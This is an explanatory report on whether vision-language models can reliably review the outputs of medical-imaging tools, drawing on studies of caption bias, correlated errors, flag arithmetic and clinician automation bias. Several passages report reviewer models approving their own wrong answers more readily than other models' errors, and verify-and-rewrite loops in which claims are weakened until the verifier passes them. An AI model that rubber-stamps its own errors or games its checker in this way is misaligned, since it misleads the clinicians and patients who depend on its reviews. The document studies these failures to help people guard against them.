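The first step in the clinic's plan was to check the quality of the photograph, and a builder might well give that job to a vision-language model. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) tested 16 open models on rating fundus photographs, OCT scans, X-rays, mammograms and other medical images from 1 to 5. The researchers damaged the images in seven ways, at five levels of severity.

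The models did respond to some kinds of damage. Pixelation lowered the average score by 20.6%, from about 3.3 to 2.6, while changes in brightness lowered it by only 0.8%. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, cut its scores for pixelated fundus photographs by 67.7%. But InternVL-14B raised its scores by 31.4% when the researchers added random specks to mammograms from a calcification dataset. Calcifications are tiny bright deposits, so the model may have mistaken the specks for medical detail.

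The researchers then left the images undamaged and added one sentence to the prompt. Saying that the picture came from a world-class institution raised the average score by 17.15%. Saying that it came from an old device lowered the score by 14.7%, about 70% of the drop caused by actually pixelating the image. Some models' scores changed far more. On the calcification mammograms, the added sentences raised InternVL-8B's scores by an average of 95.6%.

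These figures are changes from each model's own starting score, so they don't show whether that score was right. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may behave differently. A builder can check for this fault by sending the reviewer the same image twice with different captions. The simple remedy is to leave the hospital, the operator and the device out of the reviewer's prompt. If the device matters, as the scanner's make did for the bleeding detector, a fixed rule can account for it separately.

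### Approving its own work

Checking an answer about a medical image is often no easier than finding it. To check the claim "the nodule is in the left lung", a model has to find the nodule, which is the same task that produced the claim. Self-review relies on checking being easier, as it is for an equation, where the checker can substitute the solution and see whether it works.

The models in *Verification Mirage* accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy averaged only about 55.5% across the five sets of questions, where guessing would give 50%. Together, these figures imply that they accepted a little over 80% of right answers, so their approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right. Five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on ordinary photographs than on medical images. None of the seven types of medical question was consistently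 safe.

In a test with 20,394 wrong answers, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. Every model judged every answer without knowing which model had written it. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.32 (Lingshu-7B) and 8.53 (MedGemma 1.5 4B) times as high when the answer was its own. For example, if a model accepts 60% of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 means that it accepts about 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means about 93%.

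Part of this is a general preference for familiar answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own answers in both groups. On average, the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers, but it varied widely between models.

A reviewer's mistakes do more harm when its verdicts guide repeated revisions. In one experiment, each model answered, reviewed itself and revised for five rounds. Depending on the set of questions, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong but approved at the end, and only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck as the reviewer, accuracy stayed at 41.3%, so MirageCheck prevented the decline but corrected few errors overall.

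A reviewer may approve errors made by its own underlying model more readily than errors made by other models. This failure can look like a well-behaved system in a log, because the reviewer approves quickly and raises few objections. A builder can detect it by giving the reviewer known errors from both sources and comparing the approval rates.

### Shared blind spots and other model families

A reviewer that uses a different model from the diagnostic tool may still make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models from one leaderboard on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models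 from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong option more often.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern, in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

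Panels of reviewers suffer from the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and a standard formula turns that into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.391 between judges, a panel of nine is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items.

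Choosing a reviewer from another model family helps, but two studies suggest the effect is small. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on simple true-or-false claims, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared the answers of 15 commercial and open models.

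| Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both models accepted (Gorbett and colleagues) | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation of errors on mixed questions (Chen) | 0.528 | 0.459 |
| Correlation of errors on harder questions (Chen) | 0.402 | 0.380 |

Gorbett and colleagues used a different type of classifier and found that pairs of models from different families jointly accepted slightly more false claims than pairs from the same family (8.9% against 8.4%). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a reviewer's accuracy matters more than whether it comes from a different company.

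The results are more favourable when the reviewer checks another language model's work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and measured how much more often an answer was right once a reviewer had accepted it. The improvement was largest when the reviewer came from another model family and smallest when models reviewed themselves. Song also found that different models caught somewhat different errors in software and documents. Two reviews by the same model both caught 52.2% of the planted errors that either caught, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Using a different model probably helped in these studies partly because it avoided a model's leniency toward its own answers, which plays no role when neither model wrote the claim.

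The direct medical evidence is mixed. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five small open models on 432 X-rays of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected none of them, while MedGemma-4B detected 38% and Lingshu-7B 67%. The two that detected none wrote fluent explanations that named the signs of a collapsed lung and then said they were absent. If one of these two models reviewed the other, it would approve every missed case. HuatuoGPT-Vision did much better on lung nodules, so a reviewer's average accuracy can hide a condition it always misses.

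*PSF-Med* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It recorded which questions medical vision-language models answered differently after a rewording, and the average correlation between models was only 0.07. That correlation covers only changes in answers, though, and two models can both give wrong answers that stay the same when the question is reworded.

Giving models the same evidence can make them agree, even if they have different weaknesses. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues gave 34 models the same retrieved background for 169 written radiology questions. The median share of models choosing the most popular answer rose from 85% to 97%. The average share of models with the right answer also rose, from 74% to 81%, but on 11 questions (7%) the models converged on a wrong answer. The Evaluation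 Agent in the eye-disease system receives the same retrieved text as the planner, so it runs the same risk.

Some errors that two reviewers share can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite claims. For the clinic, a pair could be "the ratio is above 0.60" and "the ratio is 0.60 or below". If two reviewers each accept both claims, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers contained no contradiction.

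A doctor is less likely than another language model to make the same mistakes as the reviewer. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, language models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and individual physicians often supplied the diagnosis the models had missed. This supports sending disputed cases to a doctor rather than to a third model.

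None of these studies measured how often a vision-language reviewer makes the same errors as a specialist segmenter or classifier, which is what a builder most needs to know. The two kinds of model learn from different data, so they could share fewer errors than two language models do. They could still share many errors on faint or ambiguous images.

### Evidence that reviewers can tell right from wrong

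A reviewer can be useful despite these failures. The Checker used one of the small models that did badly in *Verification Mirage*, yet it separated good contours from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.93 in eyes with glaucoma.

Commercial models also do better on real images than their results on erased lesions might suggest. Gurram and colleagues tested three of them on 116 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames from a hospital that had supplied none of MedScope's training images. Gemini 4 Argon answered "absent" or referred the case on 81.0% of the frames without a polyp and 28.4% of the frames with one. If it reviewed a polyp detector's findings at those rates, without deferring to the detector, it would catch 81% of the false detections and wrongly flag 28% of the correct ones.

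Training on the review task can make a large difference. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) gave a language model a report and a classifier's scores for the X-ray, and asked whether they were consistent. The untrained model was right 52.7% of the time, while a model that used only one of the two inputs would score 50%. After training on 1,816 examples, it reached 94.5% on one part of the test, where fixed rules using the same scores reached 81.5%. The rules did just as well as the trained model at finding omissions (98.2% against 97.4%), which fits the earlier argument for using code to check completeness.

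Language models not trained to review reports have a weaker record. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports that two general models from 2024 and 2025 failed at this task when given no examples.

### Which failures shrink in stronger models

Deference to a tool is the only one of these failures that clearly fell from the older to the newer models, and the reason is uncertain. Better image reading doesn't explain the drop, because Claude Opus 5 had the lowest accuracy of the four models before seeing any claim (72.2%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest (90.0%). Roy and colleagues also compared each model's answers after a true and a false tool result. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases, and Haiku 4.5 did so in 4 of 20. The newest model may have resisted false findings mainly by ignoring the tool,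 in which case it would also be slow to accept a correct finding it had missed. Deference to the quoted radiologist stayed high in all four models.

Even the strongest models still confirm lesions that have been erased. The commercial models recognise intact lesions far more reliably than most small models, but their gaps (0.269 to 0.470) overlap with those of Qwen3.5-4B and Lingshu-7B.

More capable models may be even more lenient toward their own work. Lu and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. They tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and *Verification Mirage* tested only small ones, so the size of the effect in current commercial models is unknown.

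In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but a second strong model is more likely to repeat the ones that remain. Ouaari and colleagues did not test the largest models, so the effect of captions on those models' image-quality scores is still an open question.

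## How the reviewer's errors combine with the tool's errors

A reviewer that catches most wrong outputs can still raise mostly false alarms, because a good tool produces far more right outputs than wrong ones. The share of flags that mark real errors depends on the tool's error rate (e), the reviewer's catch rate (s), and the reviewer's false-flag rate (f). Whether the flags help depends on what the system does with them.

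### Counting the flags

Suppose the clinic's segmenter produces 1,000 cup-to-disc ratios. The reviewer has a catch rate of 78% and a false-flag rate of 24%, the same rates as Zhang and colleagues' Checker had on eyes without glaucoma. The table compares a segmenter that is wrong 5% of the time with one that is wrong 20% of the time.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | e = 5% | e = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 200 |
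| Wrong outputs caught | 39 | 156 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 11 | 44 |
| Right outputs flagged | 228 | 192 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 15% | 45% |
| Share of passed outputs that are wrong | 1.5% | 6.7% |

The last two rows come from these formulas:

share of flags that are real = e × s / (e × s + (1 − e) × f)

share of passed outputs that are wrong = e × (1 − s) / (e × (1 − s) + (1 − e) × (1 − f))

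With the better segmenter, only 1.5% of the ratios that pass review are wrong, compared with 5% before review, but about six out of seven flags are false. A clinic that photographs 40 patients a day would get about 11 flags, and one or two of them would be correct.

Raising the reviewer's catch rate barely changes the share of its flags that are right. A reviewer that caught all 50 errors but still flagged 228 correct outputs would be right in 18% of its flags. Lowering the false-flag rate from 24% to 5%, with the catch rate still at 78%, would raise that share to 45%.

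These numbers are only illustrative. They are based on the assumption that the reviewer's rates stay the same when the segmenter improves, but a better segmenter's remaining errors may be smaller and harder to see, in which case the catch rate would be lower than 78%.

### Withholding a flagged output

The simplest response to a flag is to withhold the output. In the 5% example, this removes 39 wrong ratios and 228 right ones, leaving more than a quarter of the patients without a ratio.

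Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to the diagnosis. Let h be the increase in the chance of a wrong diagnosis when the answering model receives a wrong ratio instead of none. Let c be the increase when it receives no ratio instead of a right one. Withholding helps when:

e × s × h > (1 − e) × f × c

In the 5% example, withholding helps only if c is less than about 17% of h. The value of h varies greatly between models. In Roy and colleagues' pilot, a tool that returned false findings lowered accuracy by 75.0 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.3 for Sonnet 4.6, 15.0 for Sonnet 5 and 5.6 for Opus 5, compared with having no tool. Withholding would therefore help Haiku 4.5 as long as losing a right result lowered its accuracy by less than about 13 points. For Opus 5, the limit would be about 1 point. The pilot was small, so the exact limits are unreliable, but a model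 that is less affected by wrong outputs has less to gain from a filter.

### Overruling the tool

The reviewer could also replace the output, for example with its own estimate of the ratio. If the replacement repairs a share r of the real errors it catches and spoils a share b of the right outputs it flags, overruling helps only when:

e × s × r > (1 − e) × f × b

Suppose r is 80%. With the better segmenter, the reviewer repairs 31 of the 39 errors it catches, so it does net harm if it spoils more than 31 of the 228 correct outputs, or about 14%. With the worse segmenter, it repairs 125 errors and does net harm only if it spoils more than 65% of the 192 correct outputs. A reviewer that improves the results of a poor tool may therefore make results worse after the clinic buys a better tool.

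In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) derives an easier-to-use form of the same condition, which is that the share of flags that are real must exceed b / (r + b). In the radiology study that combined coded rules with a checker, 32% of the blocks were justified, so b would have to be less than about half of r to meet the condition.

Detecting an error is often easier than repairing it. Hegde used LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, on school mathematics questions. A detector flagged 540 of 1,319 answers as wrong, and 87.6% of those flags were right, but a second attempt repaired only 12.3% of wrong answers. With the same number of retries, even a perfect detector would have added only an estimated 66 correct answers, or five percentage points. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that used newer models and checked their own work on command-line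 tasks. Their error signals were right 92.65% of the time on average, but detecting an error still didn't always lead to a correct final solution.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured every term in the overruling formula. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small 2026 model, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Different reviewers then judged the same 100 solutions, and the model could revise each rejected solution once.

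| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Repaired | Spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (itself) | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Gemini caught 41 errors when it reviewed itself, compared with 27 for gpt-oss-20b, but it ended up with fewer right answers. It repaired only 9 of the errors it caught, while gpt-oss-20b's objections led to 12 repairs. Choosing a reviewer by catch rate alone would therefore have meant picking the less useful one.

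Self-review also looks safer in this table than it was. The model rejected 18 correct answers but kept 15 of them anyway, and the three it changed became wrong. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, final accuracy would have dropped to 43%, below the score without any review. A pipeline that automatically swaps in the reviewer's value would change the answer after every mistaken rejection.

Tanveer calls the study a pilot, and the difference in final accuracy between self-review and review by gpt-oss-20b wasn't statistically significant. The rejection rates for gpt-oss-20b may also be too low, since 16% of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted those as acceptances.

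Correcting medical text can also remove some errors while introducing others. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier rejects claims and another step rewrites them. The system cut the number of false claims from 284 in the first drafts to 49 in the final answers, but its corrections had introduced 17 of those 49. In 15 of these 17 cases, the verifier rejected a correct claim and the rewrite made it false.

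The loop ends when the verifier finds no more errors, but the paper warns that the answer may still be wrong. The rewrite may have fixed the error, or it may only have weakened the claim enough for the verifier to accept it. For the eye clinic, "the ratio is 0.70" might become "the cup may be enlarged", which is harder to refute and less useful to the doctor.

### Referring the case to a clinician

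A clinician who receives a flagged case also overrules or confirms the tool, so r and b apply to people too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for both. Four radiologists made 1,760 second readings of mammograms, each covering one breast, after a first reading by either a commercial AI tool or another radiologist.

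| First reading | Number | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 55 (6%) |

Overall, the second readers corrected 48% of the wrong readings and introduced errors into 5% of the right ones. A clinician who handled the 267 flagged ratios in the 5% example at those rates would correct about 19 errors and create about 12, a net gain of seven right answers from 267 extra readings. With the worse segmenter, the same clinician would correct 75 errors and create 10.

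The figures for an eye clinic would differ, because measuring an optic cup is a different task from finding a tumour, and because 85 of the 220 women in the study had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. Still, it is too optimistic to count every referred error as corrected.

### Running the tool again

Running the tool again makes sense if it crashed or if the clinic can give it new input, such as a sharper photograph. Otherwise, a deterministic segmenter will draw the same mask from the same photograph, and any change in the verdict will come from the reviewer.

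Unlike a segmenter, a language model can use written feedback to revise its answer. In the review loop in *Verification Mirage*, the model received its previous answer, the verifier's verdict and explanation, and a request to look at the image again and correct its answer. This can fix a real error, but the model is asked for a correction even if its previous answer was right.

Suppose the system allows three reviews and accepts the output the first time it passes. If the verdicts are independent, the probability that the reviewer flags a wrong output all three times is 0.78³, or 0.47. The wrong output therefore passes 53% of the time, compared with 22% for a single review. In the 5% example, 26 wrong ratios would pass instead of 11.

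The same three verdicts give very different results under other rules:

| Rule, if verdicts are independent | Catch rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 78% | 24% |
| Three reviews, accept if any passes | 47% | 1.4% |
| Three reviews, follow the majority | 88% | 15% |
| Three reviews, reject if any flags | 99% | 56% |

Accepting an output if any review pass approves it makes the reviewer very lenient. This removes nearly all the false flags but misses more errors, so retries added to make the system safer make it less safe. The majority rule looks best because it reduces both false flags and missed errors.

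But the same model reviewing the same mask is unlikely to give independent verdicts. If it always repeated its first verdict, all four rules would give the same result, and 22% of wrong outputs would pass however many reviews the system ran. The true figure for "accept if any passes" is probably between 22% and 53%.

A majority vote can even make things worse. It removes mistakes the reviewer makes only occasionally, but if the reviewer accepts a wrong answer more often than not, repeating the review makes acceptance almost certain. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of passing any one review, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single review accepts 47% of the wrong answers. With enough reviews, the majority vote accepts almost all of the first group and almost none of the second, or about 60% of the wrong answers. If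 40% of all answers are right and the reviewer consistently accepts nine out of ten of those, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56% to 50%.

### When the tool and the reviewer fail on the same images

Checks are most valuable when they fail independently. Cymek (2024) explains in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that if inspectors work independently and each finds 70% of defects, two together find 91% and three find 97.3%. Cymek adds that people who check the same thing are rarely independent.

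Suppose the segmenter is wrong on 5% of photographs and the reviewer misreads 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of the photographs. If their mistakes have a correlation ρ, the formula becomes:

both fail = e × m + ρ × √(e × (1 − e) × m × (1 − m))

Suppose the segmenter fails on 5% of photographs and the reviewer on 10%. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 5 photographs in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.3, both fail on about 25 in 1,000. The reviewer still reads 90% of all photographs correctly, but it misses about half of the segmenter's errors. At a correlation of about 0.69, the highest possible with these error rates, it would miss every one.

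A correlation of 0.3 is plausible, since pairs of language models from different families had a correlation of 0.26 in one of the earlier experiments. The reviewer's general accuracy therefore can't be used as its catch rate. A catch rate measured on the segmenter's errors already includes the effect of the correlation.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI tool and a human reader can miss the same cases. The researchers, some of whom work for the tool's maker, used independent readings of 6,904 fundus photographs to simulate a screening programme. The AI and one retina specialist each read every photograph, and a second specialist decided only the cases on which the two disagreed.

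| AI error | Diabetic retinopathy | Age-related macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms corrected | 65–70 of 72 (90–97%) | 230–338 of 358 (64–94%) |
| Missed cases corrected | 17–20 of 37 (46–54%) | 2–20 of 67 (3–30%) |

The ranges cover different combinations of specialists. Correcting a missed case required both specialists to outvote the AI. For retinopathy, the specialists' overall rates suggest that each recognised roughly nine out of ten cases. If their misses had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have corrected about 80% of its missed cases, rather than the actual 46–54%. Many of the photographs that the AI misread were evidently difficult for the specialists too.

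The programme still achieved a sensitivity for retinopathy of 95.9% to 96.8%, close to the 97.4% for specialists alone, with about half as many human readings. But when a programme refers only disagreements, no one rechecks a case that both readers missed. Likewise, if a clinic refers only flagged outputs, no one rechecks the errors that its reviewer shares with the tool.

### From a wrong mask to a wrong diagnosis

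One undetected error can also spread through the later steps. Suppose the segmenter draws the cup too large, so the code calculates a cup-to-disc ratio of 0.70 instead of the correct 0.45. The report writer then calls 0.70 a warning sign for glaucoma, and the answering model recommends further tests.

Every step after the segmentation was correct for the input it received. Checks of the division and of the ratio quoted in the report would both pass. The ratio, the report and the recommendation agree, but they all depend on the same contour, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Only a comparison with the photograph, or with a measurement made from a different mask, can reveal the error.

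Adding more language models to the review doesn't solve the problem of tool errors either. Zhang and colleagues tested three systems in which several language-model agents discuss a case, using the same Qwen3-VL-8B and the same unfiltered glaucoma contours. Their balanced accuracies were 0.586, 0.627 and 0.650, compared with 0.636 for the model with no tool outputs. On chest X-rays, where the tools were better, the same three systems scored between 0.700 and 0.760, all above the 0.676 without tools. The quality of the tool outputs seems to have mattered more than the number of agents discussing them.

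How much a mask error matters depends on the clinic's threshold for ordering further tests. Suppose it orders them when the ratio is 0.65 or higher. If the segmenter measures a true ratio of 0.45 as 0.56, the error exceeds the 0.10 cutoff used in the glaucoma tests, but the decision stays the same. If it measures 0.62 as 0.67, the error is only 0.05, but the clinic orders unnecessary tests. A reviewer that caught every error above 0.10 would still pass this one. The clinic could use code to refer any case with a ratio close to 0.65, as it can with classifier scores near a threshold.

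### The clinician who relaxes

In most clinics a doctor would read the result after the review. That adds another check, but the doctor may look less carefully at a result the reviewer has already approved. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system. Roy and colleagues distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses something the system failed to flag, from commission errors, in which a person gives up a correct judgment because of a wrong suggestion.

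Suppose the doctor would catch 60% of the segmenter's errors alone, but only 20% once a reviewer has approved the results. Without the reviewer, 20 of the 50 errors in the 5% example reach the patient. If the reviewer catches 39 errors and all 39 are repaired, the doctor misses about 9 of the remaining 11, so patients are better off. If the reviewer catches only 20, the doctor misses 24 of the remaining 30, which is worse than having no reviewer.

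The general condition is:

s × r > 1 − (1 − doctor's catch rate alone) / (1 − doctor's catch rate after review)

With 60% and 20%, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%, so the reviewer has to catch and repair more than half of the errors. A reviewer that catches 78% of them and repairs 80% of those it catches fixes 62%, which is enough, but not by much.

In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected. The robot's marks were almost always right, but it missed five defects near the end. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for those working after the robot. Both groups inspected nearly the whole of each board and rated their own effort as high, so neither measure would have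 revealed the lower detection rate.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases when the readers used the tool.

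| Experiment | Caught alone | Caught after the machine | Errors the reviewer must repair to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Circuit boards | 84% | 66% | 53% |
| Mammograms | 71% | 39% | 52% |

The break-even points are surprisingly similar, although the drops differ in size. The break-even points are probably too low for a real clinic, because both experiments measured how well people did alone on the items the machine had missed, and people might do better on the easier errors that a reviewer would catch. Neither experiment tested people working after both a tool and a reviewer, and approval from a second machine could affect them more or less than these experiments found.

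Averages can also hide the fact that some readers do worse with a tool. Roy and colleagues cite earlier research by Povyakalo and colleagues on computer-aided detection, an older kind of prompt for mammogram readers. The prompts raised the sensitivity of the least discriminating readers by 0.016 but lowered that of the six most discriminating readers by 0.145.

### When the machine is confidently wrong

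The best-known experiment on wrong suggestions is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, all three experience groups got about 80% of their ratings right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

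These figures shouldn't be used directly to forecast results in a clinic. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they think is AI advice. Users might also lose trust over time in a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases.

Later studies suggest that experience often protects readers from false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked a false aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on cases where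 the AI gave a false alarm. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers think readers can dismiss false prompts, and they want manufacturers to focus on reducing misses. This would make a reviewer's mistaken approvals more dangerous than its mistaken flags, at least with experienced doctors.

### What to show the clinician

An obvious remedy is to have the doctor read the image before seeing the machine's result. Cymek's experiments give some support for this. Second inspectors who saw the first inspector's marks searched for less time than the first inspectors had, while those who saw no marks showed no sign of reduced effort. But the version without marks produced more false alarms than working alone, and teams in both versions found more targets than individuals.

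Having doctors judge an image before they see the AI's rating may not prevent errors if they can change their answer later. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms and the researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's ratings. The radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding. When they had already made a correct judgment, they switched to the wrong one in 33.9% of cases. The two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2% when the radiologists also saw heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI, but the heatmap session always came last, so some of the improvement could be due to practice.

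Showing a reviewer's doubts as well as its approvals may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. Each physician assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the closest evidence here to a reviewer helping a doctor, though the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

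When a case is referred to an eye doctor, it may be better to ask a specific question than to show the disputed answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers helped people on items the model had got right. It did not help significantly on items the model had got wrong, where people usually adopted a wrong answer. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, showed no such imbalance. The eye doctor might therefore be asked to mark the top and bottom of the cup on the photograph before seeing the segmenter's 0.70.

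Clinics still shouldn't hide that a result came from a machine. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, second readers corrected errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether a person or the AI had read the image first, and in 13.6% when they didn't. Adjusted for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one.

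Doctors can also trust a machine too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of about 55,000 women reported by DOTmed, an AI tool read mammograms alongside two radiologists. Clinicians called back 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, even though the AI's flags found cancer at a higher rate. If an eye clinic's doctors dismiss the reviewer's flags in the same way, r falls, and patients benefit little even if the reviewer has a good catch rate.

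## Testing the reviewer before and during use

The calculations so far depend on the reviewer's catch rate and false-flag rate. A clinic can't take these from a published study, because they vary with the diagnostic tool, the patients, the language model and the prompt. The clinic has to measure them before anyone relies on the reviewer, and keep checking them during use.

### Deciding what counts as an error

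The clinic should define an error before it runs the reviewer, because anyone who decides unclear cases after seeing the verdicts will be tempted to favour the reviewer. For the glaucoma question, the clinic could count errors per cup-to-disc ratio, with one ratio for each eye and the same 0.10 cut-off as in the glaucoma experiment. A misplaced cup that leaves the ratio unchanged would then not count as an error.

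The clinic also has to decide when a flag counts as catching an error. A reviewer might flag a wrong ratio but attribute the error to the outline of the disc when the outline of the cup is wrong. That flag is still useful if every flagged case goes to a doctor, but not if the reviewer's objection guides an automatic correction. The test should record both whether the reviewer flagged the error and whether it identified the right fault.

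Experts then decide which outputs are wrong, without seeing the reviewer's verdicts. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example. The researchers tested a language model that judges a chatbot's answers to patients' questions about surgery. Before the judge ran, two physicians independently rated each of 1,285 answers and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The researchers refined the judge's prompt on 132 made-up questions, then left it unchanged for the real ones.

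The judge caught 322 of 357 wrong answers (90%) and wrongly flagged 50 of 928 right ones (5%). The judge and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), so they could have made some of the same mistakes, but the judge also had access to approved guidance that the chatbot had not retrieved. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each answer as independent even though the answers went to only 112 patients. An eye clinic that counts a patient's two eyes separately would have the same problem.

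### How many natural errors a test needs

Natural errors are the mistakes a tool makes in ordinary use. The fairest way to collect them is to have experts check a random set of recent outputs, including the ones that look fine. Most of that effort goes into confirming right answers. If the segmenter is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain only about 50 errors. The 95% margin on the catch rate, s, depends on that smaller number:

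margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / number of errors)

| Outputs checked | Natural errors | Margin on a catch rate of 78% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 11.5 points either way |
| 2,000 | 100 | 8 points |
| 5,300 | 265 | 5 points |

If a test set of 1,000 outputs contains 50 errors and the reviewer catches 39 of them, its measured catch rate is 78%, but its true catch rate could be between about 66% and 90%. The estimate of the false-flag rate is more precise because it is based on the 950 correct outputs. A measured false-flag rate of 24% would be accurate to within 3 percentage points.

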